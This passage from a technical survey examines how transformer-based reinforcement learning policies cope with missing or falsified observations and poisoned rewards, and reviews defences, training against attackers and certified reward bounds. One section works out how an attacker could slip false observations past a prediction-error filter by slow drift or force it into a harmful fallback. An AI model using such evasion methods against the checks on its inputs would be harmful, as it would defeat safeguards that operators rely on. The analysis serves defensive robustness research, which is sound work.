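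A policy that gains more from its history presumably also loses more when part of that history is false. The Kitchen result does not test this, because the windows were clean when the policies acted. For the same reason, it does not show that a longer window protects against corruption at test time.

### Missing frames

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping*, studied a remote-controlled robot whose observations sometimes fail to arrive. Their method, DeFog, fills the gap with the last observation that did arrive and gives the network a count of how many steps old it is. This count, the drop-span k, has its own learned embedding ψ(k). The state token at step t becomes

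$$u_t = \phi(\hat s_t) + \psi(k_t) + \omega(t),$$

where $\hat s_t$ is the last state received, φ is the state encoder and ω(t) marks the position in time (Hu and colleagues left ω out for the MuJoCo robots). The return-to-go token gets the same treatment. Actions need none, because the policy always has a record of what it did.

Training uses ordinary recorded runs. The program marks a random share of frames as dropped, usually 50 to 90%, and replaces each with the most recent frame it kept. In the MuJoCo tasks, it draws a new set of dropped frames every 100 training steps so that every frame is eventually used. The network is still trained to predict the recorded action. In the MuJoCo tasks, a second, shorter stage then adjusts only the drop-span embedding and the layer that outputs actions.

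Hu and colleagues tested the trained policies with up to 90% of frames missing. On Walker2d with expert data, DeFog's return barely fell at a drop rate of 80%, while the plain Decision Transformer's fell to nearly zero once the rate passed 67%. With no frames missing, DeFog performed as well as the plain Decision Transformer.

At a drop rate of 90%, the newest available observation is nine steps old on average. About one window in eight contains no fresh frame, so all twenty state slots repeat a single old one. Only the drop-span and the record of the policy's own actions still change. In the extreme case, Hu and colleagues gave a HalfCheetah policy only the first observation of the run, and it kept running smoothly for more than 24 frames. The repetitive motion of running must have helped. When they also hid the past actions during training, performance got worse.

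In the ordinary Decision Transformer, missing one reward makes every later return-to-go value wrong. DeFog also avoids this problem because, in the setting of Hu and colleagues, the robot adds up its own rewards and sends the running total. The next frame to arrive therefore corrects the return-to-go, however many frames were lost before it.

A missing frame is easier to handle than a false one if the network receives a signal that the frame is missing. Suppose a policy has to estimate a constant quantity from a window of twenty readings. If nineteen are missing and marked as such, the remaining one is enough. If an adversary can replace readings with false ones that look genuine, the policy can only be sure of the answer while at most nine are false, because ten matching false readings are as convincing as the ten true ones. The difference between nineteen and nine comes entirely from the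 marking, though this calculation is idealised, since a real robot's state changes at every step.

The drop-span also limits how wrong the old frame can be, because the frame was true k steps ago and its error is no larger than the distance the robot has moved since. An unmarked false observation has no such limit, and the policy has no signal showing which of its slots to discount.

Hu and colleagues found that DeFog did worse without its drop-span embedding, which marks repeated frames, and they call this embedding the key factor in the method. The repeated frames were identical with and without it, so the difference comes from the marking. DeFog also did worse when they added noise to the repeated frames, and more noise did more damage. Hu and colleagues leave inaccurate observations, such as blurred images or wrong velocities, to future work.

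DeFog did poorly in the benchmark of Xu and colleagues, where the training data contained false values that were not marked. It averaged 38.1 under random corruption, below the plain Decision Transformer's 45.1. The difference was largest for corrupted states, 33.9 against 46.0. DeFog may have done worse partly because it hides frames from datasets that were already very small.

### Histories that drift without an attacker

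*Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem that can occur without a faulty sensor. During training, every window comes from a recorded run. At test time, the policy's own actions produce the history, which over a long run can become unlike anything in the training data. The robots in *BPP* lost track of past events for a similar reason.

To detect this drift, Gautam and colleagues trained a small separate network on the recorded data to predict the next state, and ran it alongside a plain Decision Transformer on Maze2D-medium, a maze navigation task. The prediction error rose above its normal range during the run and stayed there for long stretches. The share of runs with elevated error grew as time went on.

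Their method, the Trust Guided Decision Transformer, builds the predictor into the policy. After each step it computes the average squared error per state coordinate,

$$e_t = \frac{1}{d}\,\|\hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1}\|^2,$$

where $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state, $s_{t+1}$ the observed one and d the number of coordinates. It then averages the last ten errors into a rolling score S. To set a threshold, Gautam and colleagues computed the same rolling score on recorded runs that they had kept out of training, and took the 95th percentile.

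The policy considers four context lengths, 1, 5, 10 and K = 20 steps, and keeps a separate rolling score for each. One decision proceeds as follows:

1. The network proposes one action from each context length.
2. The program discards every length whose score is above the threshold.
3. A critic, a separate network that estimates the future reward of an action, picks the best of the remaining proposals. If no length remains, the policy uses the shortest one.
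4. After the next state arrives, the program updates all four scores, using the action that was actually taken.

Running four context lengths takes about four times as much computation per step as running one (2.48 milliseconds versus 0.62 in their test). Earlier methods also varied the context length during a run, but chose it by estimated value alone. Gautam and colleagues compared their rule with that approach and two others, using the same trained network and critic for all four. The results for Maze2D-medium are as follows.

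| Rule for choosing the history | Score | Steps with error above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 steps | 56.3 | 30.1% |
| Shortest context after each violation | 58.2 | 11.5% |
| Critic alone chooses the length | 60.1 | 28.7% |
| Threshold first, then critic | 68.6 | 8.6% |

The longest unbroken run of high error was about eight times shorter with the full method than with the critic alone. The table's last column overstates the effect of the filter, because the filter rejects contexts by the same score that the column measures, so the column would improve almost by construction. The returns are independent evidence of the improvement. On this task, the full method's return is 66.1 in the main comparison and 68.6 in the ablation, both well above the 60.1 of the critic alone.

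Most of the improvement over the plain Decision Transformer, which scored 8.7 in the same ablation, came from training with the critic and the predictor. The filter itself added less on other tasks. On Maze2D-umaze, a smaller maze, it raised the score from 87.1 to 91.3. On Hopper with medium-expert data and on one of the Kitchen tasks, the critic alone did slightly better.

The simple reset did not do better because discarding history can also hurt performance. The reset cut the share of high-error steps on Maze2D-medium by more than half, yet gained only 1.9 points over always using 20 steps. It lost 2.2 points on HalfCheetah with medium-replay data and 6.7 on one of the Adroit tasks. The Trust Guided Decision Transformer used all four history lengths and returned to longer ones when their scores recovered.

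### Why the threshold carries no guarantee

The threshold comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns errors on held-out data into a bound on future errors. If the new scores were exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carried no information, a new score would exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time. Gautam and colleagues do not claim this guarantee for their policy because consecutive rolling scores share nine of their ten errors, the states in a test run depend on the policy's earlier actions, and the policy acts differently from whatever produced the recorded data.

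In the paper's own measurements with the filter switched on, the share of steps above the threshold was more than 5% in 20 of 22 tasks. It reached 11.8% in one of the AntMaze tasks, where a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze, compared with 48.7% for the plain Decision Transformer on the same task.

A coverage guarantee on the prediction error would not by itself bound the loss of reward, because an action can be wrong even if the network predicts its consequences perfectly.

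### What a reset restores

In Gautam and colleagues' experiments, a reset shortens the history that the policy reads. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms that follow instructions, uses "reset" differently. It includes 20 kinds of disturbance that begin during a run, such as a moved object, a blocked path or a camera fault. These disturbances lowered the success rate by an average of 26.5 percentage points across 17 policies.

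The benchmark compared several ways of recovering for five of these policies. One was a reset, which moved the robot back to its pose before the disturbance. Compared with carrying on, the reset changed average success by between −0.4 and +2.5 points for four of the policies and lowered it by 31.6 points for the fifth, OpenVLA-OFT. The small effects are unsurprising, since returning the arm to its earlier pose does not put a moved object back or repair a camera.

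The result therefore does not show whether clearing a false observation from a policy's context would help. The benchmark also defines a policy as choosing its action from the current observation and the instruction, and such a policy has no history to clear.

Pausing had a larger effect. It raised success by 18.9 to 28.1 points for the same four policies and lowered it by 15.7 points for OpenVLA-OFT. Some of the disturbances were temporary, so they may have ended during the pause. A pause might also help a window policy, because waiting K steps would push a false observation out of the window. But pausing would only be safe if the robot could stand still without falling, and it would fill the window with K idle actions that may look nothing like the training data.

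### Could an attacker evade a prediction-error filter?

Gautam and colleagues did not test their filter against an attacker. The filter compares the predicted state with the observed state, and an attacker who controls the sensor can choose what state is observed. The following calculations illustrate their rule with invented error sizes.

Suppose that the normal error is 0.02, the threshold is 0.05, and states are scaled so that each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. One false observation usually causes two large errors. The first comes when it arrives and differs from the prediction. The second comes one step later, when the network predicts from the false state and the next true observation does not fit. If both errors have size E, the rolling score stays within the threshold as long as

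$$\frac{2E + 8 \times 0.02}{10} \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad E \le 0.17.$$

That allows a deviation of about 0.41 per coordinate from the prediction, roughly three times the normal deviation. The attacker can also put the whole deviation into a single coordinate, because the error is an average over all coordinates. That coordinate could be off by about 1.4 standard deviations in Hopper, whose state has 11 coordinates, and by about 3.2 in Kitchen, whose state has 60.

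An attacker who can alter every observation can do more damage by moving the reported position away from the true one a little further at each step. Each false observation then nearly matches the prediction made from the previous one, so only the increment counts toward the filter's error. Here the increment can be 0.17 per coordinate, since $0.02 + 0.17^2 \approx 0.05$. After twenty steps the reported state is off by about 3.5 standard deviations, without the filter having rejected any observation.

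The attack works best where the robot moves the same way wherever it is, such as on an open floor. In a maze, the false position would eventually pass through a wall, and the prediction error would rise. The attack also fails under the sparse threat model if the attacker can alter only a few observations in each window.

A large false observation is easy to detect, but the rule responds to it badly. The same false observation affects all four context lengths, so their scores jump together and the program rejects every length. The policy then falls back on the shortest context just when the newest observation is false, so it discards the nineteen correct observations and keeps the false one.

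If the false observation arrives at step j, the two large errors stay in the rolling scores through step j+10. From step j+11, the full 20-step context can pass the filter again, although it contains the false observation through step j+19. For these nine decisions, the policy may read the false observation with no warning, unless that observation also spoils the predictions made from the long context. The 5-step and 10-step contexts no longer contain it by step j+11.

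Averaging over twenty errors instead of ten would close this gap, and Gautam and colleagues found that their returns on the two mazes were stable with that setting. But each false observation would then count for less in the average, so with the same threshold, the largest undetected E would rise from 0.17 to 0.32.

An attacker could also trigger the fallback on purpose. One large false observation every eleven steps, about 9% of the total, would keep all the scores above the threshold, so the policy would always run on the shortest context. In some tasks that would be nearly as harmful as a successful deception. The Pong policy of Chen and colleagues lost almost all of its skill when its window was cut to one step.

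For large, isolated faults, combining the two methods might work better. When an observation differs greatly from the prediction, the program could treat it as missing, repeat the last trusted observation and mark the repeat with a drop-span, as DeFog does. The false observation would then never enter the policy's window. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Gautam and colleagues tried this. The combination would not help with the slow drift, because each step looks plausible.

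An experiment could measure how much the filter protects the policy by letting the attacker use the policy's own next-state predictor. At each step, the attacker would look for the false observation that changes the action most while keeping all four scores below the threshold. The experiment would then compare the reward lost under this attack with the reward lost when the same attacker faces a policy without the filter.

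## In-context reinforcement learning with poisoned rewards

A Decision Transformer learns its task in training and uses its context window to work out its current situation. An in-context reinforcement learning agent also has to work out the task from its history. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) define this approach as one where the weights stay fixed after training and the agent improves at a new task only through what its context contains, such as past observations, actions and rewards. An attacker who alters a reward at test time therefore changes what the agent learns. Run and Ding list this kind of context poisoning among the field's open problems.

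### How a reward becomes evidence

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). Unlike the Decision Transformer, DPT does not use a return-to-go. In training, the network receives a state and some recorded interactions from a randomly drawn task, and learns to predict the best action in that state. At test time, the record starts empty and fills with the agent's own interactions.

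The simplest tasks are bandits. The agent repeatedly chooses one of five "arms", and each arm returns a noisy reward around a fixed mean that the agent does not know. Lee and colleagues drew the means at random between 0 and 1 and gave the noise a standard deviation of 0.3. The context holds all 500 of the agent's pulls, so a false reward at step 21 is an input to all 479 later decisions.

Lee and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes this as three implicit steps. The network forms a probability distribution over the tasks that could have produced its record, draws one task from it, and acts optimally for that task. In the first step, the network treats a false reward as genuine, so it assigns more probability to tasks that would produce such a reward.

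### One false reward in a two-armed bandit

The following example is a calculation, not an experiment. Arm A has a true mean of 0.7 and arm B of 0.5. The agent has pulled each arm ten times, and every reward was honest. Arm A paid 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.65, 0.75, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so its sample mean is 0.7. Arm B's is 0.5. On the next pull of arm A, the honest reward is 0.7, but an attacker subtracts 3 and the agent sees −2.3. Arm A's sample mean drops to

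$$\frac{7.0 - 2.3}{11} = 0.427,$$

which is below arm B's. If the agent now pulls arm A another m times and receives 0.7 each time, the sample mean is $0.7 - 3/(11+m)$.

| Further honest pulls of arm A | Sample mean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.427 |
| 5 | 0.513 |
| 19 | 0.600 |
| 49 | 0.650 |
| 289 | 0.690 |

Arm A overtakes arm B again after five pulls, but its mean takes 49 pulls to come within 0.05 of the old value and 289 to come within 0.01. A running average that gives weight 0.9 to the previous average and 0.1 to the new reward would be within 0.05 after 18 pulls, but it would be noisier throughout.

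The mean recovers only if the agent keeps pulling arm A. An agent that always picks the highest sample mean switches to arm B, and if arm B keeps returning 0.5, it never goes back. The single false reward then reduces its total reward by about 96, or 0.2 per step for 479 steps. Posterior sampling is safer. If it treats the noise as normal and has no prior knowledge of the means, the false reward cuts its chance of choosing arm A on the next step from 93% to 29%. That chance rises again with each uncorrupted reward from arm A, so the agent collects the five it needs in about thirteen steps on average.

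The false reward barely changes the median, lowering it from 0.70 for arm A's ten honest rewards to 0.65. The median would be 0.65 even if the false reward were −2,300. The next honest reward of 0.75 or more brings it back to 0.70.

The median protects less well when false rewards keep coming. In *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018) studied bandits in which each pull returns, with probability ε, a sample from an arbitrary distribution. Their methods use the median, and they point out that even infinitely many samples only partially identify the true distributions. With the noise above, if 40% of an arm's rewards are far too low, the median settles about 0.29 below the true mean. An attacker who lowers one arm's rewards and raises another's can therefore reverse the order of two arms whose true means are up to 0.58 apart. If 10% of the rewards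 are false, the largest gap that can be reversed is about 0.08.

### Training an agent against its attackers

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) trains a DPT to withstand false rewards. The attacker replaces the reward at each step with probability ε, which is 0.4 in the main experiments, so about 200 of the 500 rewards in the bandit are false. The basic bandit attacker creates a false reward by adding a fixed amount φ(i) to the reward of arm i.

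The attacker's budget B limits the ℓ2 norm of the vector of shifts, one entry per arm. It is not a total budget for the run. With B = 3, the attacker can lower one arm's reward by 3 every time it gets the chance. The limit is also soft, because the attacker maximises

$$-\,(\text{the agent's true reward}) \;-\; 10\,\max(0,\ \|\phi\|_2 - B),$$

along with a similar penalty on variance. Going over the budget by one unit pays off if it costs the agent more than ten units of reward.

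Sasnauskas and colleagues trained AT-DPT by following ordinary pretraining with 20 rounds of adversarial training on 200 bandits in parallel, each with its own attacker. In each round, the agent played all 500 steps with poisoned rewards. The attackers then updated their reward shifts by reinforcement learning, using the true rewards, and the agent learned to predict the best arm from the poisoned record, with an oracle supplying the correct answer. The agent was never told which rewards were false or whether an attacker was present.

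### Regret with and without the defence

Regret is the total reward an agent loses by not always pulling the best arm. Choosing arms at random would give a regret of about 167 over 500 steps. The first column below gives each method's regret against attackers trained to defeat that method. For AT-DPT, these attackers came from a different training run and were not used in its training. The second column gives regret under random shifts within the same budget.

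| Method | Trained attacker | Random shifts | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Corruption-robust UCB | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Thompson sampling is posterior sampling for bandits, and UCB picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. The robust UCB first removes a share ε of the highest and of the lowest rewards from each arm. At ε = 0.4 it keeps only the middle fifth, which is close to taking the median. It still did badly, and the calculation above suggests this is because the best two of five random arms are on average only 0.17 apart, well within the range that the attacker can reverse. With only 10% of rewards poisoned, and all three methods facing attackers aimed at AT-DPT, regret was 14.1 for AT-DPT,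 18.9 for the robust UCB and 27.8 for Thompson sampling.

Sasnauskas and colleagues attribute AT-DPT's advantage to what it learned about the tasks and the corruption. A reward of −2.3 is nearly impossible from an arm whose mean lies between 0 and 1, so an agent that expects false rewards can ignore it. AT-DPT's regret was 29.3 when both training and testing used a smaller budget of B = 1, no better than at B = 3. This fits the explanation, since smaller shifts may be harder to tell from noise.

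AT-DPT did worse against random shifts than against trained attackers, possibly because it learned to exploit patterns in the attacks. For example, if an attacker usually lowers the best arm's rewards, AT-DPT could use that pattern to identify the best arm, but random shifts provide no such information. Sasnauskas and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, part of AT-DPT's robustness depends on the attacker behaving as it did in training. A version trained at B = 1 and tested on random shifts at B = 5 had a regret of 69.8, compared with 41.9 for the robust UCB, although both figures vary a lot between runs.

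The defence also worked in tasks where actions change the state. In Darkroom2, the agent searches a 5×5 grid for two hidden goals that give rewards of 1 and 2 per step, and the attacker can change a reward by at most 1. When each method faced an attacker trained against it, AT-DPT collected a total reward of 242 over 200 steps, and DPT collected 144. Natural policy gradient, a standard learning algorithm, collected 229 after 100 training episodes on the task. Without an attack, AT-DPT collected less than DPT, 267 compared with 307. In Miniworld, where the agent navigates from small camera images, AT-DPT scored 105 and DPT 70 under attack, and both scored about 110 without one.

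One Darkroom2 attacker added 1 to the reward at the better goal, so the agent saw a reward of 3, a value that never occurred in pretraining. The agent then stayed at a low-reward cell, so a false reward can evidently do harm by being too high. After another round of training, the agent ignored the false value.

### Attackers that adapt

The fixed shifts above are a weak form of attack, since the attacker cannot choose when to corrupt a reward or react to the agent. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained adaptive attackers, which are transformers with the same design as the agent and read the whole interaction so far. The regrets below are for ε = 0.4 against attackers targeting AT-DPT.

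| Agent | Fixed shifts | Adaptive attacker | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT, trained on fixed shifts | 22.8 | 88.1 | 13.8 |
| AT-DPT, trained on adaptive attackers | 38.0 | 37.1 | 21.3 |
| DPT | 61.6 | 97.9 | 12.1 |
| Corruption-robust UCB | 88.4 | 85.1 | 15.8 |

Training against fixed shifts gave the agent almost no protection against an adaptive attacker, which raised its regret from 14.1 to 44.6 by poisoning only 10% of rewards. Training against adaptive attackers helped a great deal but made the agent worse in the other two settings.

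Sasnauskas and colleagues argue theoretically that if training reached an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the attacker could gain by changing strategy, the agent would be doing posterior sampling with a posterior that accounts for the corruption, and its performance would hold against any other attack within the budget. They leave to future work a proof that training reaches even an approximate equilibrium. The adaptive results show a further limit, since an equilibrium with fixed-shift attackers does not cover attackers that can react. All of these results are empirical, and none of the experiments alters a single reward and measures how long the agent takes to recover.

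### A summary in place of the records

A long-running agent cannot keep every record. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) proposes Recurrent Summary Memory (RSM), a transformer that reads the raw records of the current 32-step segment and a summary made of four learned vectors. When a new segment begins, the network computes a new summary from the old one and the finished segment's records, then deletes those records. The summary is trained only on how well the agent's later decisions turn out.

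Each kind of memory was trained on tasks of at most 500 steps, then run on some of the tasks for 4,000 steps with the weights frozen. In Key-to-Door, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a key and a door that stay in the same places. In MazeRunner, it looks for three goals in a hidden maze with scrambled controls. The scores count doors opened or goals reached in 500 steps.

| Memory | Key-to-Door, first 500 steps | Key-to-Door, last 500 | MazeRunner, last 500 | Memory size at step 4,000 |
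|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSM | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 | 250 KB |
| Full history | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 | 24.6 MB |
| GRU | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 | 3 KB |
| RSM without a carried summary | 2.0 | 2.9 | 19.2 | 250 KB |

The full-history transformer was run on far longer contexts than it was trained on, so its collapse is not evidence against keeping raw records in general.

### Would the summary drop a false record?

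Wang, Xue and colleagues did not corrupt any records, so we have to infer from their other tests how long a corrupted record would affect the agent. The raw record is gone after at most 32 decisions. Any effect after that has to pass through the summary, the agent's later records or the changed environment.

The clearest case is the T-Maze task, which, unlike the Endless T-Maze, has a single 128-cell corridor and shows the cue only at the first step. RSM rewrote its summary four times before the turn and still turned correctly in every test run. If an attacker flipped the cue, the agent's inputs up to the turn would be identical to those of an ordinary run with the opposite cue, so it would turn the wrong way. The same applies to the GRU and the full-history transformer, which also solved every run.

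In Key-to-Door, later experience can correct the summary, but the correction may be slow. Halfway through a run, Wang, Xue and colleagues replaced the agent's summary with one from a different room. On its next attempt, the agent went first to where the key was in the other room far more often than an agent whose summary they had cleared. It also opened fewer doors for the rest of the task, through several more rewrites of its summary. Replacing the whole summary is a much larger disturbance than one false record, so this indicates only that a wrong summary can persist.

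Outdated records had a similar effect. When the room changed every 500 steps, RSM opened a door in 34% of the new rooms, compared with 72% for the version without a carried summary. Wang, Xue and colleagues suggest that information from the old room biased the search, but their experiment does not show which information.

They also prove that each vector in the summary stays within a fixed size, however long the agent runs, so a false record cannot make the summary grow without limit. The bound does not imply that the record's influence fades, because a summary that stores the wrong key position can be as large as one that stores the right position.

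In the bandit example, an agent can summarise arm A by its number of pulls and the sum of its rewards, which are 11 and 4.7 after the false reward. If it deletes the individual records, it can keep updating the mean but can no longer compute the median or remove the −2.3. A full-history agent could still discount that reward hundreds of steps later, once it had seen enough uncorrupted ones. An agent with RSM would have to recognise it before the next rewrite, with at most 31 other raw records for comparison.

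## Certifying total reward when old frames stay in the input

Sasnauskas and colleagues measured how much reward their agent kept against attackers they had trained, but could not say how much it would keep against every possible attacker. Kumar and colleagues use a method called policy smoothing to prove a lower bound on total reward against any attacker that falsifies observations within a total budget B. The proof makes no assumption about how the policy uses old observations, so in principle it applies to a policy that rereads a long window of them.

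### Noise on every observation

Policy smoothing adapts randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an input and derives a guarantee from how often the noisy system succeeds. At each step t, the agent receives an observation that the attacker may have shifted by $\epsilon_t$, adds Gaussian noise $\delta_t$ with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and acts on $o_t + \epsilon_t + \delta_t$. The agent draws the noise once per step, so the method needs almost no extra computation. Kumar and colleagues also add noise during training.

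The noise hides small shifts. If σ is 1 and the attacker shifts a reading by 0.1, the noisy reading has almost the same distribution as it would without the attack, so the policy's behaviour changes little on average.

The usual proof fails in this setting because the attacker is adaptive, choosing each shift after seeing the states, observations and actions so far. In image classification, the attacker commits to one shift before the noise is drawn. The clean and attacked inputs then follow isotropic Gaussian distributions that differ only in their centres, and the proof needs only the distance between those centres. In a run, the agent's first action may reveal the noise in its first observation, and the attacker can use this when choosing the second shift.

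For example, suppose the attacker leaves the first observation alone and shifts the second by B only if the first noise value was positive. The second input is then centred on the true value in half the runs and on the true value plus B in the other half. The two inputs are no longer jointly Gaussian, so the classification proof does not apply.

### From an adaptive attacker to a single shift

The proof builds on the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics. Suppose we know only that a run succeeds with probability at least p when there is noise but no attack. By the lemma, the successful runs in the worst case are those whose probability under attack is lowest relative to their probability without it. These runs all lie on one side of a plane if the attack is a fixed shift, but the set can be very complicated if the attacker adapts.

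Kumar and colleagues avoid computing the complicated set. They prove an adaptive version of the lemma, which shows that no adaptive attacker can push the worst-case probability lower than a very simple attacker can. The argument has four steps:

1. Replace any random choice by the attacker with the fixed choice that does the most damage.
2. Let the attacker spend whatever budget is left at the last step, since a larger shift there can only lower the worst-case probability.
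3. Take the last two steps that the attacker perturbs. Once the earlier part of the run is fixed, so is the combined size of these two shifts. The noise is equally spread in every direction, so the worst-case probability depends only on that size. An attacker who spends it all on the earlier of the two steps does just as well.
4. Repeat step 3 back to the start of the run. The attacker ends up putting all of B into one coordinate of the first observation.

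The remaining problem has one dimension. In the worst case, the run succeeds when one noise value, with standard deviation σ, falls below a threshold that it meets with probability p. Shifting that value by B lowers the probability of success to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The table gives the guaranteed probability of success for several values of p.

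| Success rate under noise, p | B/σ = 0.5 | B/σ = 1 | B/σ = 2 | B/σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

The bound is tight, meaning that nobody can prove a better one from p and B/σ alone. Kumar and colleagues show this with a one-step game in which the agent earns a reward only if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is below a threshold. In a real game, though, using the whole budget on the first frame is not necessarily a good attack, and in Pong it would usually achieve very little.

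When a game has scores rather than a simple success or failure, the bound applies to the probability of reaching at least each possible score. Multiplying each bound by the gap to the next lower score and adding the results gives a bound on the average. Suppose that under noise an agent scores 10 in 60% of runs, 5 in 35% and 0 in 5%, for an average of 7.75. It scores at least 5 with probability 0.95 and 10 with probability 0.60. At B/σ = 1 these probabilities are at least 0.74 and 0.23, so the average score is at least 5 × 0.74 + 5 × 0.23, or about 4.8.

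### One noise draw per frame

The proof treats a run as an exchange between two systems. One contains the environment and the agent, and the other adds the attacker's shift and the noise to each new observation. The first system may respond in any way to everything that has happened so far, so the proof allows for a transformer's window, recorded actions, a summary and a changed environment. The bound covers direct and indirect persistence together, and the window length K does not appear in it.

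This holds only if the agent adds noise to each frame once, when the frame arrives, and stores the noisy version. The noise on a frame then stays fixed when the policy rereads it, just as the attacker's distortion does. Kumar and colleagues added noise this way in their experiments, where the agents read four or five frames at a time.

Suppose instead that the program stores each frame as it arrived and draws new noise for every reading. The proof must then count each reading as a separate observation. The shift $\epsilon_j$ appears in up to K of them, and the total size of the attack can reach

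$$\sqrt{\sum_j K\,\|\epsilon_j\|_2^2} = \sqrt{K}\,B.$$

With p = 0.95, K = 5 and B/σ = 1, the effective ratio is 2.24 and the guarantee falls from 0.74 to about 0.28. With K = 20, the guarantee falls to 0.002.

A more careful proof would not remove the loss. Averaging K independently noisy copies of the same frame reduces the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$ but leaves the attacker's shift unchanged, so the shift becomes easier to detect. This averaging would occur if the policy's actions revealed what it reads and the environment added those actions up.

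The same question arises with a Decision Transformer's return-to-go if the attacker can also falsify rewards. If it changes the reward at step 100 of a 1,000-step run by e, all 900 later return-to-go values are off by e. If the program adds new noise to each of these values, the change counts 900 times in the proof, for a total L2 size of 30e, and rereading the window adds more. If the program instead adds noise to each reward before subtracting it, the change counts once, but the noise accumulates, and its standard deviation reaches about 32σ by the end of the run.

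### Tests on four games

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on four tasks. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. One-round Pong ends at the first goal, typically after about 100 steps, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. They stopped Freeway, an Atari game, after 250 steps. In Mountain Car, the agent must drive a car to its destination within 999 steps. The certification rate of Zhang and colleagues counts unchanged actions, so it does not apply to Mountain Car, where the action is continuous.

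For each noise level, they played 10,000 episodes with noise and no attacker and computed a 95% confidence bound from the results. They also attacked undefended agents of the same design. At each step, the attack uses the agent's own value estimates to look for actions much worse than the best one. It then searches for a small change to the newest frame that makes the agent choose one of them, and stops as soon as the action flips, which saves budget for later. If it can't induce a sufficiently bad action, it leaves the frame unchanged.

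In one-round Pong and Cartpole, the undefended agents under this attack scored less than the certified minimum of the smoothed agents. This is strong evidence that the bounds are useful in these two tasks, because the certified minimum holds against every attacker within the budget, and a better attack could only lower the undefended agents' scores further.

The attack picks each change for its effect on the current action, without accounting for the four later decisions that use the same frame. The measured scores may therefore understate the harm a false frame can do while it stays in the input. The certificate covers attackers who do account for those later decisions.

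Window lengths can also be compared in Cartpole, because one observation contains the complete state. The undefended agent that read five frames was much more vulnerable than the one that read a single frame. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the likely cause was the larger network input, 20 numbers rather than four. A distorted frame also stays in the input for five decisions, which may have contributed, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

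Under attack, the smoothed agents scored well above the certified minimum. The bound may be loose for these games, or the attack may be weak. The attack chose its target by averaging value estimates over 128 noise samples, but the agent acts on a single sample that the attacker cannot predict, so a change that works on average can fail at a particular step.

### Why the guarantee weakens in long runs

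Most real disturbances, such as the error from a slightly miscalibrated sensor, continue throughout a run. If every observation is off by 0.1σ, the ℓ2 norm of the total disturbance over T steps is $0.1\sigma\sqrt{T}$. The table shows the guarantee at the lengths of the four tasks for an agent that succeeds in 95% of noisy runs. These values are calculated, not measured in the experiments.

| Steps in the run | Total perturbation B/σ | Guaranteed success |
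|---|---|---|
| 100 (one-round Pong) | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 200 (Cartpole) | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| 250 (Freeway) | 1.58 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 (about the limit in Mountain Car) | 3.16 | 0.06 |

After 1,000 steps the guarantee is almost gone, even though each observation is off by only a tenth of the noise level. To guarantee a 50% success rate, the agent would have to succeed in 99.92% of noisy runs. A run four times as long tolerates half as much error per step.

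Kumar and colleagues saw this problem in a full game of Pong, which ends when one player scores 21 goals. The certified minimum no longer exceeded the score of an undefended agent under attack. They explain that the bound must also hold for games in which one perturbation damages all later rewards, while each round of Pong starts almost afresh. To do the same damage per round, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the noise the agent can tolerate does not grow to match.

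Sampling error may also explain part of the failure. Suppose a game has 21 independent rounds, the agent wins each with probability 0.95 under noise, and the attacker's budget B allows a shift of σ in every round, so B/σ is 4.58. If we knew the exact distribution of rounds won, the bound would guarantee an average of about 13 wins. But Kumar and colleagues estimate the distribution for full Pong from 10,000 games, using an inequality that subtracts about 0.014 from every probability to allow for sampling error. In our example, that subtraction limits the certified probability of reaching any given score to 0.986 even without an attack, and the guaranteed average drops below 0.2 wins.

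At such a large B/σ, the result depends on outcomes too rare to appear in 10,000 games. Estimating them would take more than a million games, or about two months of computing at the roughly four seconds per game that Kumar and colleagues report. Real rounds of Pong are not fully independent, so these numbers are only illustrative.

A bound that does not depend on length is possible when the model's outputs do not affect its later inputs. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, studied models that read the last w items of a stream, such as a speech recognizer. They score each prediction from 0 to 1 and add Gaussian noise to the inputs. The average score then falls by at most

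$$w\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where ε is the average size of the perturbation per item and erf is the Gauss error function.

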